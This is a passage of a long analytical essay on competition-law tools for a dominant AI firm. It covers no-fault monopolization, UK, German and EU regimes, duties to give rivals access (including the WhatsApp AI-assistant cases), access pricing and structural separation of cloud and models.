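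The officials wanted to drop the requirement to prove misconduct partly to save time. In three large cases, including the government's case against IBM, arguments about conduct had taken between 30 and 60 percent of the trial or litigation time. The officials also thought that focusing on conduct led courts to ban particular practices even when the monopoly could survive without them.

Robert Bork, then a Yale law professor and a leading critic of antitrust enforcement, argued that lasting monopoly has only three causes: mergers, predation and superior efficiency. Other laws deal with mergers, so a court that ignored conduct would have no way to tell predators from efficient firms. Dougherty and colleagues replied that luck, weak rivals and the risk of challenging a large incumbent can also preserve a monopoly, sometimes long after its original advantage has gone. They would protect efficiency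 by asking what a break-up would do, which they thought more useful than asking how the firm had won.

Suppose again that training makes up half of the leading firm's $4 cost per task. After five years, a court splits the firm into two companies, each with a copy of the model and half the customers. Each company now has to pay for its own training, so its cost rises to $6 a task. Competition could still bring the price down from $9 to around $6, which would save customers up to $3 billion a year, even though the work would cost $2 billion more. A court concerned with efficiency would probably refuse the break-up, whereas one concerned with prices would order it. The officials' article can be read as supporting either decision.

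A national commission set up by President Carter considered the plan and reported in January 1979. The majority thought a no-fault approach would be "a logical solution" to several problems with monopoly cases, but recommended only that Congress look into it. They wanted Congress to decide how to define monopoly power, which defences to allow, and whether the rule would discourage firms from growing or strike the public as unfair. The Cato Institute's *Report of the President's Commission on Antitrust* was more dismissive, calling no-fault monopoly yet another way to get at the problem, "whatever the problem may be".

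Congress never passed any of these proposals. Ronald Reagan won the presidency in 1980, and his administration abandoned the IBM case in 1982, 13 years after it began. The proposals fell "of their own weight", as First admits. Their history shows that they were hard to enact, but it is very little evidence of how they would have worked, because no court ever applied them.

Section 5 of the FTC Act might allow a no-fault case without new legislation. It prohibits "unfair methods of competition", and in 1972 the Supreme Court said the FTC could consider public values beyond those in the antitrust laws when deciding what is unfair. *Submission from Robert Lande*, sent to Congress in 2020, argues that no-fault monopolization should violate Section 5. It also recommends a new law with a strong presumption against any firm that has 67 percent of a market.

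The FTC itself has rejected a case similar to one against the leading AI firm. DuPont could make a white pigment more cheaply than its rivals, and used that advantage to expand aggressively. Handler and Steuer (1980), in *Attempts to Monopolize and No-Fault Monopolization*, quote the FTC's unanimous decision in DuPont's favour, in which the agency said antitrust should not block competition based on efficiency "even if monopoly is a possible result". In 1984 a federal appeals court also refused to let the agency condemn independent business conduct under Section 5 without some sign of oppressiveness. A pure no-fault case would probably fail unless the courts changed their minds.

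### Britain's market investigations and strategic market status

British law allows the state to break up a company that has done nothing wrong. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can investigate a whole market for features that restrict competition, such as one firm's size, a common contract term or customers' reluctance to switch. If the CMA finds harm, it can ban practices, cap prices or make a firm sell part of its business. It normally has 18 months to investigate and can extend this to 24.

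The best-known example is BAA, which owned seven British airports, including Heathrow, Gatwick and Stansted. Its airports handled about 90 percent of air passengers in south-east England. BAA held this share because the government had privatised the airports as a single company in 1987, not because it had excluded competitors. The CMA's predecessor began an investigation in March 2007 and decided two years later that BAA must sell Gatwick, Stansted and one of its two largest Scottish airports. BAA sold Gatwick in 2009 and Edinburgh in 2012, but it fought the decision in court and didn't complete the sale of Stansted until 2013, almost six years after the investigation began.

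A market investigation could cover the leading firm, since its 90 percent share and its rivals' inability to match its costs are both features of the market. The firm would be a harder case than BAA, whose position came from how the government sold it. The CMA has also used this power on cloud computing, a layer of the AI supply chain. That investigation took almost 22 months and ended in July 2025 with a recommendation to consider Amazon and Microsoft under a newer regime for digital companies.

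That regime, which began in January 2025, lets the CMA give a company "strategic market status" in a particular digital activity. The company must have worldwide turnover above £25 billion or British turnover above £1 billion. Kennedys' *The UK digital markets regime in action* sets out the other two conditions: "substantial, entrenched market power" and "a position of strategic significance". The CMA has nine months to decide and must look at least five years ahead when it assesses market power. A designation lasts five years, during which the CMA can impose conduct requirements (rules written for that company) and open a further investigation if it wants stronger remedies.

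Google was the first company to receive the status. The CMA opened the case in January 2025 and designated Google's search business that October. Tobitt (2025) reported in *Google search, AI Overviews, AI Mode and Discover designated for UK regulation* that Google handled more than 90 percent of British searches. The designation covers the AI-written answers in Google's search results but not the company's Gemini assistant, although the CMA said it would keep this exclusion under review.

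The first rule for Google's search business came in June 2026, almost 17 months after the case opened. The CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) makes Google give publishers control over how their search content is used in generative AI. Steptoe's *The Tiger Awakes* describes two other kinds of requirement, on ranking search results fairly and on letting users move their data to other services.

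These rules would not do much to help a new AI company reach customers. In June 2025 the CMA (2025) planned to make Google offer users a choice of search services, possibly including AI assistants, but those first requirements did not include this. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *KGI Public Comment CMA Google SMS Proposed Conduct Requirements* (2026) criticized the proposals for ignoring Google's payments to be the default search engine on other companies' devices and browsers. It noted that Google had also agreed to supply the AI behind some iPhone features.

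The leading firm could qualify for the status if about one-seventh of its sales, or a little over £1 billion a year, were in Britain. The CMA could then require it to trade on fair and reasonable terms. But the firm would have a good defence if rivals seemed likely to catch up within five years, because its market power would not be entrenched.

### Germany's two powers and the Digital Markets Act

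Section 19a of the German competition act has applied since January 2021. The Federal Cartel Office first decides whether a company has "paramount significance for competition across markets", based on factors such as its financial strength, its data and its control over other businesses' access to customers. For the next five years, the office can ban that company from certain practices, such as favouring its own products, unless the company proves they are justified. By the end of 2024, the office had designated Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Alphabet's designation took about seven months and Apple's almost two years.

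Each designation applies to the whole company, so the office can pursue a practice involving Google's or Microsoft's AI without designating the company again. An independent AI developer would need its own designation. Section 19a also covers only companies with substantial business in networks or in markets that connect different groups of users, as a marketplace connects buyers and sellers. The leading firm sells a service to insurers, so the section probably wouldn't cover it.

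Section 32f, which Germany added in November 2023, applies to any industry. If the office finds, after an inquiry into a sector, a significant and continuing disruption of competition that its other powers are unlikely to end, it can order a firm to provide access to data or change its contracts. As a last resort, it can make a dominant firm sell part of its business. The law sets a target of 18 months for the inquiry and another 18 for the remedy. The office opened its first case in 2025, on wholesale fuel. Section 32f fits the leading firm much better than Section 19a does, but the office would still have to show a disruption of competition beyond the firm's success.

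The EU's Digital Markets Act relies more on fixed numbers. It applies to "gatekeepers", companies that provide at least one of ten listed services, such as search engines, operating systems, virtual assistants and cloud computing. The European Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it has:

- annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion for three years, or a market value of at least €75 billion; and
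- at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU for the listed service, for three years.

A company must report within two months that it has met these thresholds. The Commission then has 45 working days to designate it as a gatekeeper, and the company then has six months to comply with a standard list of duties and prohibitions. Most of the process is therefore over within a year. The Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, and can order it to sell a business if it repeatedly breaks the rules.

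The act's list of services does not include general-purpose AI models. It can still cover a chatbot that counts as a search engine or virtual assistant, or an AI feature that is part of a listed service. In November 2025 the Commission began investigating whether to designate Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, even though they had not met the numerical thresholds. The act would be a poor fit for the leading firm, because its worldwide revenue is only $9 billion, its customers are insurers rather than 45 million individuals, and checking claims is not obviously a listed service.

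### Excessive prices

Under European law, regulators can also challenge the price itself. They must show that the margin is excessive and then that the price is unfair, a test that comes from *United Brands* (1978), a case about Chiquita bananas. The EU's Court of Justice overturned the Commission's finding of unfair pricing in that case because the Commission had not worked out what the bananas cost to supply.

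The leading firm's markup of 125 percent over its $4 cost looks less excessive once failed attempts are counted. Only one of the ten companies that tried to build such a system succeeded, and the other nine lost $18 billion between them. Recovering that sum over ten years at 10 percent interest would take about $2.90 a task. If a court allowed for this, the cost would be about $6.90 and the markup only 30 percent. The firm would have difficulty arguing for this, because the Court spoke of costs "actually incurred", and other companies incurred these losses. Its investors would reply that nobody would have taken the risk for a price that covered only the winner's costs.

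Even if the margin is excessive, the old suppliers' price of $10 helps the firm at the second step. It is a reasonable comparison because those suppliers make no monopoly profit. An authority could argue that $9 is unfair in itself and disregard the $10 price, but the English Court of Appeal held in 2020, in a case about an epilepsy drug, that an authority must fairly consider comparisons the firm puts forward. The authority would have a much stronger case if the old suppliers closed and the firm then raised its price to $12. Recent cases have mostly involved old medicines like the epilepsy drug, whose development costs date from long ago.

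### Whether such rules penalise success

The main objection to all these rules is that they could apply to a firm for doing what competition law is meant to encourage. Lande favours a presumption based on market share, but accepts that sanctions on every monopoly could send a perverse signal to firms that compete hard but fairly. Under his 67 percent threshold, the leading firm might choose to shrink from 90 percent of the market to 66, most easily by raising its price. About 267 million tasks a year would then go back to suppliers whose costs are $10 per task, compared with the firm's $4, wasting about $1.6 billion a year.

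Supporters reply that the law can regulate a firm's position without punishing the firm. The CMA says strategic market status is not a finding of wrongdoing. Under Section 32f, the German state pays a firm half the difference if a forced sale raises less than an auditor's valuation. Dougherty and colleagues pointed out that their plan was milder than existing law, which allows criminal penalties and makes monopolists pay private plaintiffs three times their losses. They also cited studies in which shareholders had gained from past break-ups.

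This is a good answer to the complaint that no-fault rules are unfair, but a weaker one to the worry about incentives. An investor deciding whether to back one of the ten companies cares how much profit the winner will keep, whatever the law calls the part it loses. A waiting period protects that investment better. The FTC officials' five years would be slightly too short for the ten companies to recover their spending, but a court case would easily add the extra year they need. By 1980 the officials wanted a longer period and some protection for recent unpatented inventions. Strategic market status has no waiting period, so the CMA could act much sooner, although a conduct requirement would usually cost the firm far less than a break-up.

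## The case for making the firm give rivals access

Making the leading firm give its rivals access would avoid the main cost of a break-up, which is paying for training twice. The firm would keep its model and customers, but rivals could use the model, or something else they lack, to compete with it.

A refusal to deal is a firm's decision not to supply a rival, or to supply it only on unworkable terms. An essential facility is an input that a monopolist controls and that rivals need and cannot reasonably duplicate. In the past, American courts fairly often ordered monopolists to share such inputs, but they hardly ever do now. European courts are more willing to order sharing.

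### American law up to Aspen

In 1889 the financier Jay Gould and several railroads formed a company to run the rail terminals at St. Louis. It came to control both railway bridges over the Mississippi there and the main ferry. By 1912, when the Supreme Court decided *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association*, 14 of the 24 or so railroads serving the city owned the company. The Court thought it impractical for every railroad to build its own bridge. It told the owners to admit any other railroad as a co-owner on reasonable terms, and to let those that did not join use the tracks on an equal footing. The case was easier than one against a single firm, because the owners were competitors acting together.

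*Otter Tail Power v. United States* (1973) did involve a single firm. Otter Tail sold electricity in 465 towns in Minnesota and the Dakotas. When some towns decided to run their own electricity systems, Otter Tail refused to sell them wholesale power or to carry other companies' power over its lines. The Supreme Court ruled against Otter Tail 4–3.

Ten years later a federal appeals court turned these cases into a test. MCI sold long-distance calls but could reach its customers only through AT&T's local telephone networks. In *MCI v. AT&T* (1983), the court required a plaintiff to prove four things:

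1. a monopolist controls the essential facility;
2. a competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it;
3. the monopolist has denied the competitor the use of it; and
4. the monopolist could feasibly provide it.

In *Essential Digital Facilities* (CPI Antitrust Chronicle, 2023), the lawyer John Taladay stresses that the essential facilities test is hard to meet. One appeals court treats a facility as essential only if whoever controls it can eliminate competition in the market that depends on it, so being very useful isn't enough. Some appeals courts have never adopted the test, and neither has the Supreme Court.

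The Supreme Court upheld liability on another ground in *Aspen Skiing* (1985). One company owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen, Colorado, and a rival owned the fourth. For years they sold a joint six-day pass. After a dispute over how to divide the money, the larger company pulled out and refused to sell the rival lift tickets for a replacement pass, even at full retail price. The rival's market share fell from about 16 percent in the last season of the joint pass to 11 percent three years later. The Court upheld a verdict against the larger company without deciding whether its mountains were an essential facility. A company that turns down full price for its own tickets is probably giving up money now to weaken a competitor.

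### Trinko and the retreat from forced sharing

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 made local telephone companies open their networks to competitors at regulated prices. Verizon was slow to fill its rivals' orders and paid $13 million after regulators stepped in. A New York law firm that bought its telephone service from AT&T then sued Verizon under Section 2 of the Sherman Act. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in *Trinko* (2004).

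The Court gave three reasons to be wary of forced sharing. A monopolist that must share has less reason to invest, and so does a rival that can use what it would otherwise have to build. Judges would have to act as central planners, choosing the price, quantity and other terms. And making competitors negotiate might help them collude. In Verizon's case, a regulator was also already overseeing the sharing.

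The Court did not overrule *Aspen*, but placed it "at or near the outer boundary" of Section 2. The ski company had ended a voluntary and presumably profitable arrangement, whereas Verizon had opened its network only because a statute forced it to. Lower courts have since treated the facts of *Aspen* almost as a list of requirements. In *FTC v. Qualcomm* (2020), an appeals court asked whether the defendant had ended a voluntary course of dealing, whether its refusal made sense only as a sacrifice of short-term profit to exclude rivals, and whether it already sold the product to similar customers.

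The leading firm sells finished insurance checks and has never sold use of its model separately, so under this approach a rival's request for access to the model would fail immediately. The approach also gives the firm a good reason never to start selling access, because a company that has always refused is legally safer than one that supplies its rivals and later stops.

### European law from Magill to Android Auto

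In the early European cases, too, plaintiffs had to prove a great deal. Three broadcasters whose programmes Irish viewers could watch each published a weekly guide to their own channels, and used copyright to stop a magazine called Magill from printing all the listings together. The EU's Court of Justice ruled against the broadcasters in 1995 because the listings were indispensable for a new product that viewers wanted and the broadcasters had no good reason to withhold them.

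*Bronner* (1998) set the general conditions. Oscar Bronner, who published an Austrian newspaper with 3.6 percent of national daily circulation, wanted to use the home-delivery network of Mediaprint, whose papers had about 47 percent. The Court said he would have to show that refusal was likely to eliminate all competition from his newspaper, that Mediaprint had no objective justification, and that the network was indispensable. To prove it indispensable, he would have to show that even a publisher of Mediaprint's size could not run a second network profitably, not just that his own paper was too small to pay for one.

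This comparison helps the leading firm. In the earlier example, a second developer that won half the customers would have costs of about $6 a task, well below the current price of $9, so a second model would pay for itself if anyone else knew how to build one. Nine companies tried and failed, so the obstacle is a lack of knowledge rather than the size of the market, and *Bronner* offers little guidance on that kind of obstacle.

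The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025), usually called *Android Auto*, made some access claims much easier. Android Auto is Google's system for showing smartphone apps on a car's screen. The energy company Enel wanted its app for finding charging stations to work with it. Google refused, citing security, the lack of a template for that kind of app, and the cost of making one. Italy's competition authority fined Google more than €102 million.

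The Court agreed that such a refusal can be an abuse even if the app can survive without the platform, provided that the owner developed the platform intending to let others use it and that access would make the app more attractive to consumers. As Clifford Chance's *The Android Auto Judgment of the EU Court of Justice* (2025) explains, the Court treated Mediaprint's delivery network differently because Mediaprint had built it for its own use. Growth by Enel and its competitors in the meantime would not by itself clear Google because, as the law firm Van Bael & Bellis (2025) notes, a refusal only has to be capable of causing harm.

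European law is therefore broader than American law in two main ways. A plaintiff need not show that the dominant firm sacrificed profit, and a firm that has opened a platform to others can have a duty to admit a newcomer it has never dealt with. *Bronner* would probably apply if the leading firm kept its model for its own insurance service. If it let outside software companies build on the model, they could argue that the model had become an open platform, though no European court has yet decided whether an AI model is one.

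### When a duty to deal does more good than harm

In *The Antitrust Duty to Deal in the Age of Big Tech*, Hovenkamp (2022) argues that courts are wrong to treat all refusals to deal alike. He imagines a company that has spent heavily on satellites and is the only source of fast internet in rural areas. He calls it a primary refusal if the company protects its existing monopoly by not letting competitors use the satellites to sell internet service. It is a secondary refusal if the company also sells internet phone calls and blocks rival calling services from its network, which gives it a second monopoly in a market that would otherwise be competitive.

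He would not have antitrust law punish primary refusals unless some other law, such as patent law or telecommunications regulation, required sharing. The company might never have launched the satellites if it had expected to have to share them. He compares a duty to deal in such cases to no-fault monopolization, because the company would be liable only for keeping what it built.

He thinks secondary refusals resemble tying and should face a similar test of whether the refusal shuts rivals out of an appreciable part of the second market. An order to end the refusal would leave the firm with its satellite monopoly and most of the reward for building it.

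Hovenkamp also finds a contradiction in American law. Courts say that exclusionary refusals are rare, but a monopolist's primary refusal is usually profitable only because it keeps competitors out. Suppose a rival offered the leading firm $4 for each use of its model, which costs $3 to supply. The firm would earn $1 per use, but the rival could then sell insurance checks for little more than $5. That competition would cut the firm's own margin from $5 to about $1, so the firm refuses. Judges who do not want to punish such refusals demand proof that hardly any plaintiff can supply, which also defeats the secondary cases that deserve to succeed.

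On his account, the leading firm could refuse to let rivals check claims with its model. It would face greater antitrust risk if it started selling software that books car repairs and blocked other companies' booking software from receiving the results of its checks.

The distinction is harder to apply once the firm sells access to its model separately. Application companies that buy access are then both its customers and its competitors in the applications market, so cutting them off looks like a secondary refusal. Refusing access would be lawful or suspect depending on whether the firm had chosen to sell the model separately, which again gives the firm a reason to keep the model to itself.

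### What the firm could share

The leading firm might control four things that rivals want: its model's weights (the trained parameters), paid access to the model, user data and compute.

A rival developer needs a model that can do the job for about $3 a task, but it does not have to be this one. Whether the rival can build an equivalent depends on how quickly the know-how spreads. A court would be unlikely to call the weights essential if other developers were a few months behind, as today's followers are, but the argument that they are essential would be strong if nobody had come close after five years.

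Sharing the weights would be technically easy, because they can be copied like any other file. But a company that receives them can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and a court cannot recall a copy that has leaked. An order to hand over the weights would also give away the firm's entire advantage, and rivals would need another order for each new model. Refusing to share the weights is the kind of primary refusal that Hovenkamp would allow.

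Paid access through an API is a much better candidate for a duty to supply. An application company needs this access if no other model is good enough at a similar cost, and it has even less chance than a developer of building its own. The firm keeps the weights, and can monitor how customers use the model, limit the volume and cut off anyone who misuses it. The main danger to the firm is that a customer will train a cheaper imitation on the model's answers, a technique called distillation. A duty to supply could reasonably let the firm ban distillation, although the ban would also protect its monopoly at the model layer.

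Access of this kind can disappear suddenly. In June 2025 Anthropic gave Windsurf, a company that made AI coding software, less than a week's notice before cutting most of its direct access to the Claude models. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and an Anthropic co-founder said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Anthropic had strong competitors, so it was free to choose its customers. A dominant firm that did the same would resemble the ski company in *Aspen*, and would face an even greater risk of liability under *Android Auto*.

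The firm's user data would include millions of claims and the corrections that insurers made to its answers. Rivals would find these useful, but the insurers have their own claims records and could give copies to anyone they liked. That makes the data fairly easy to duplicate, unless the contracts forbid it. Claims also contain medical and financial details, so handing the whole collection to competitors would be risky, even without names. In the *CPI Antitrust Chronicle*, Chris Riley argues for portability instead, meaning that users can take their own data to another service. It fits insurance well, because each insurer decides what to move. (An American court has ordered Google to share some search data, but only after finding that it had excluded rivals unlawfully.)

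Everyone who trains or runs a large model needs compute, but the leading firm is not the only source. Rivals can rent computers from several cloud companies, some of which already serve competing AI developers, so sharing is clearly feasible. Compute would become an essential facility only if the firm controlled most of the supply. Sharing compute, unlike sharing weights, also uses up limited capacity. If the firm's data centres were full and it had to give rivals a tenth of its capacity, it would complete 100 million fewer tasks a year and lose $500 million in profit. Legislatures could impose a duty to share compute by statute more easily than courts could under the existing tests.

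### Safety as a reason to refuse

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because of a leap in its hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so they could find and repair weaknesses in their software. The first partners included Google and Microsoft, which develop competing models, and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. A security company outside the programme could have complained that its competitors had a better tool.

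Anthropic was not dominant, so it had no duty to supply anyone, but a dominant firm in Europe would have to justify the same decision. Under *Android Auto*, a refusal may be lawful if access would compromise the security or integrity of the platform. Mythos mainly endangered other people's computers, so a dominant firm in Anthropic's position would need the broader defence of objective justification.

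EU judges have been suspicious of companies that take it upon themselves to protect public safety. Hilti, which made nail guns, argued that it had to keep competitors' nails out of them because those nails were dangerous. In 1991 the court replied that public authorities, not a dominant company, should remove dangerous products from the market. Anthropic's position was better because it restricted its own product rather than other companies' products. But after Hilti, a court would be more likely to ask why a firm had not gone to a regulator.

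The evidence of danger can also be mixed. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. A judge deciding whether to order access would have had to weigh this evidence within weeks for the ruling to be of any use.

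The way the restriction ended is more useful to a court than the capability estimates. It lasted about two months, until there was a less drastic way to limit the risk. In June 2026 Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. A firm that kept refusing its competitors after such safeguards existed, while supplying everyone else, would have trouble convincing a court that safety was the reason.

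The leading firm could say that checking insurance claims is harmless but open access to the underlying model is not. That may well be true, but it would justify only a limited refusal, because the firm could still offer rivals an API restricted to insurance questions.

### The WhatsApp cases

The most important access dispute in AI so far is over WhatsApp. On 15 October 2025 Meta changed the terms on which businesses connect their systems to the app, barring every general-purpose AI assistant except its own, Meta AI, from January 2026. ChatGPT and several smaller assistants had been available on WhatsApp until then.

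Italy acted first. It had been investigating since July 2025 whether Meta abused its position by building Meta AI into WhatsApp, and in November it added the new terms to the case. The Italian Competition Authority's *A576* (2025), issued on 24 December, ordered Meta to suspend the new terms while the investigation continued. Italy closed its case in June 2026 without clearing Meta. It did so because the European Commission had extended its own investigation to Italy, as Armellini (2026) reports in *Italy regulator drops investigation into Meta's WhatsApp AI bot*.

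The Commission opened that investigation in December 2025. In March 2026, after it sent Meta formal objections, Meta let other assistants back in for a fee. On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) says the ban appears at first sight to be a refusal of access to infrastructure "developed for and previously open to third parties", and treats the fee as equivalent to the ban. Ribera's *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026) says the order will last until the investigation ends, or June 2029 at the latest.

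Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to its lawyers, Slaughter and May. The court has not yet ruled, and the Commission has not reached a final decision on whether Meta broke the law.

The order might not last. It is only the second of its kind since the Commission's present powers took effect in 2004. Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants* describes an earlier order, made against the data company IMS Health in 2001. A court suspended that order within months because its legal basis was seriously open to doubt, and the Commission later withdrew it. Steptoe expects the final decision on WhatsApp to depend on whether the service is indispensable to rival assistants or just attractive. That test would favor Meta, since most people reach chatbots through the chatbots' own apps and websites. But the Commission's wording follows *Android Auto*, which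 does not require indispensability when the owner designed the platform for others to use.

The Commission has also used the Digital Markets Act to give AI assistants another way to reach users. Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point* reports that in July 2026 the Commission told Google to give competing assistants equal access to Android phone features, with most changes due by August 2027. The act did not fit the WhatsApp dispute because none of its listed duties covers AI assistants that use a messaging app's business interface.

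Both measures help AI companies reach customers through a platform that another firm dominates, but neither gives anyone access to a better model. In Hovenkamp's terms, Meta's ban was a secondary refusal, and an order against the ban does not change Meta's position in messaging.

### The price of access

A duty to supply does not help rivals unless somebody also controls the price. If the leading firm had to offer its model but could charge $8.50, a rival with the same $1 application cost would spend $9.50 on a task that the firm sells for $9. The firm could get much the same result by giving rivals last year's model or slower answers.

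American law does little about margin squeezes. In *linkLine* (2009), the Supreme Court held that a firm with no antitrust duty to deal cannot be liable for a margin squeeze, as long as its retail price is not predatory. In Europe, a margin squeeze can be an abuse even if rivals could manage without the input.

But the right price need not be zero. Under *Android Auto*, a platform owner can usually charge an appropriate fee for developing a template for a newcomer. Chan (2026) reports in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* that Meta complains some of the world's largest companies now get a paid product free. The Commission could avoid setting a fee because access had been free before October 2025 and it only had to restore those terms. A court that ordered the leading firm to sell access for the first time would have no earlier terms to restore.

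The economists Robert Willig and William Baumol developed one answer, the efficient component pricing rule. The owner charges the direct cost of supplying the input plus the profit it loses when the rival takes a sale. For the leading firm,

access price = $3 + $5 = $8.

The firm earns $5 whether it checks the claim itself or the rival does, so it has no reason to obstruct the rival. A rival whose application costs $1 must charge at least $9, so it gains nothing by entering, but one whose application costs 80 cents can charge $8.80 and win customers. The rule therefore lets in only companies that are better at the part they do themselves.

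The rule does almost nothing about the monopoly profit, because that profit is part of the access price. Customers save 20 cents a task in this example, but competition between two equally good models could save them several dollars. Baumol recognised the problem and wanted separate controls on the final price. In 1994 the Privy Council in London, then New Zealand's highest court of appeal, accepted such a charge by the country's telephone company and left any monopoly profit to price regulation. American regulators rejected the rule for local telephone networks in 1996 and based access prices on the costs of an efficient network.

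Access at cost would be far better for customers at first. If anyone could use the leading firm's model for $3, competition among application companies would push the price of a task towards $4. But the firm would then make no profit, and the ten companies needed a prize worth $20 billion. Rivals would also have little reason to train their own models when they could rent the best one at cost, so the firm might remain a monopoly even without the profit.

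A price between $3 and $8 could preserve enough of the reward, but how high it must be depends on how long investors expected the lead to last. Suppose the firm supplies a billion tasks a year, directly or through rivals, and the interest rate is 10 percent. If investors expected the lead to last forever, an access price of $5 would give the winner $2 billion a year, which is worth exactly $20 billion. If they expected a 10 percent chance each year that a better model would displace it, the price would have to be $7 for the prize to be worth the same. If the regulator still chose $5, the prize would be worth only $10 billion.

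## The case for separating lines of business

A leading firm that had to supply its rivals at a regulated price would still compete with them and gain each time one lost a customer, so a regulator would have to watch the speed, quality and timing of everything the firm sold them. Structural separation is a blunter rule that bars a firm active in one line of business from owning or running another. If the leading firm could own only the model, it would have no application of its own to favour.

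*The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (Khan, 2019) collects the American precedents for such rules and argues for applying them to dominant online platforms. Under full separation, the two businesses must have different owners. A milder version lets one owner keep both as separate subsidiaries that deal with each other as unrelated companies would. Khan, who chaired the FTC from 2021 to 2025, doubts that the milder version is enough, because someone still has to check that the subsidiaries aren't passing each other rivals' secrets.

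### Motive and means

Suppose a cloud company rents computers to an AI developer and also sells its own model. It earns $1 on each task the developer runs in its cloud and $3 on each task its own model performs. If it slows the developer's service, it loses $1 for every task the developer loses, but gains $3 for each of those tasks that moves to its own model. Slowing the service is therefore profitable if more than a third of those tasks move. A cloud company without its own model would lose money by doing this.

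The sabotage can be subtle. In 1987 a federal court listed ways telephone companies could harm the information services that depended on their lines, such as charging them higher rates, giving them poorer lines, or designing competing services around network changes that nobody else knew about yet. A cloud company could similarly deliver its newest chips late to a rival developer, or build its own model around hardware it had not yet announced.

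A ban on discrimination can be enforced only if somebody notices the discrimination and proves it. Small developers may not be able to tell deliberate delay from ordinary congestion, and may be afraid to accuse their most important supplier. Prices are also hard to judge. An opinion column in The Nation (2025) accuses Amazon, Microsoft and Google of charging customers different amounts for the same cloud service. If that is right, an unfair price would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

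Large companies also struggle to enforce promises of fair treatment. When the cable company Comcast bought NBC, it promised to group independent news channels fairly in its line-up. Bloomberg complained in 2011 that Comcast had broken the promise, and Khan cites the case as one that took years to resolve. A ban on ownership is simpler to enforce, as Narechania and Sitaraman point out, because a company breaks it just by being in the forbidden business, however it behaves there.

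But having a motive to sabotage rivals does not mean a firm does it. The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* (2025) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic rely on cloud companies for computing power. Both still built better models than the cloud companies did. One reason may be that the cloud companies own shares in them, so Amazon loses part of its investment if Anthropic does badly. A developer that has not sold a stake to its supplier lacks this protection.

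### Railroads and coal

By 1900 a handful of railroads controlled the market for anthracite, a hard coal, and six firms owned 90 percent of the country's reserves. The railroads would not give independent mines enough wagons to get their coal to market. Congress had outlawed this kind of discrimination in 1887, but it continued.

Congress therefore tried a structural rule. Starting in May 1908, the commodities clause of the Hepburn Act of 1906 barred railroads from carrying across state lines any goods they had produced or in which they had "any interest direct or indirect". It exempted timber and supplies the railroads needed themselves. An earlier draft also covered oil and gas pipelines, but those industries had it narrowed. The railroads complained, with some justification, that states such as Pennsylvania had encouraged them to buy the mines.

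In 1909 the Supreme Court upheld the rule but allowed a railroad to carry coal that it had sold before loading, or that came from a genuinely separate company in which it held shares. Justice John Harlan warned in dissent that railroads would use such arrangements to defeat the law. The government later won three cases before the Court. The first, in 1911, involved a railroad that ran a coal company as if it were one of its own departments. The second, in 1915, involved a coal company that shared directors and an office building with its former parent, and the third, in 1920, involved a holding company that owned both a railroad and a mining business. Critics still doubted that the rule had worked, because railroads continued to dominate coal. Khan reports that some blamed J.P. Morgan and other large banks, which had interests in both industries.

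A ban on ownership is easy to police only if the law defines ownership broadly. Under the 1909 reading, Amazon could probably have kept its shares in Anthropic, because the two are separate companies with separate managers.

### Banks

American law has long kept banks out of ordinary commerce. In Khan's example, a bank that owned a copper company might refuse loans to competing copper companies, or lend to their customers only if those customers switched suppliers. Losses in copper could also endanger the bank's depositors. The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 required companies that controlled two or more banks to sell most of their other businesses within two years. The act did not cover holding companies with only one bank, and by 1970 each of the six largest banks had formed one. Congress then extended the act to these companies.

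The Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 separated ordinary banking (taking deposits and making loans) from investment banking (selling new shares and bonds to the public). Its supporters feared that a bank that had lent to a struggling company would sell the company's bonds to unsuspecting customers so that the company could repay the loan. In 1999, Congress repealed the ban on common ownership of the two businesses.

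The economists Randall Kroszner and Raghuram Rajan tested that fear in 1994 by comparing securities that the two kinds of bank had sold before the act. Those from ordinary banks, which had the conflict of interest, defaulted less often. Investors seem to have known about the conflict, so the banks had to offer safer securities.

That is good evidence against assuming that every conflict of interest does harm. But investors who distrusted a bank could buy bonds elsewhere, whereas a mine beside a single railroad had no other way to ship its coal. AI developers have more choice than the mine but less than the investors. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold two-thirds of the world's cloud capacity, and all three have their own models, so a developer that leaves one for another still rents from a competitor. It can also go to a smaller supplier such as Oracle or CoreWeave, if that supplier has enough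 chips.

### Where the AI proposals draw the line

Narechania and Sitaraman would separate the cloud from the models and applications above it. They want cloud companies to sell computing power to everyone, as power companies sell electricity, and would let chips and cloud stay together if that worked better. They would also require equal access, because even a cloud company with no model could choose whom to serve or charge too much.

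The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, lists several possible separations in *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market*. The Open Markets Institute's *Engineering the Cloud Commons* proposes making the dominant technology companies sell their cloud businesses altogether. It warns that a company could use its cloud business to favour its other services, or use a popular operating system to push customers into its cloud.

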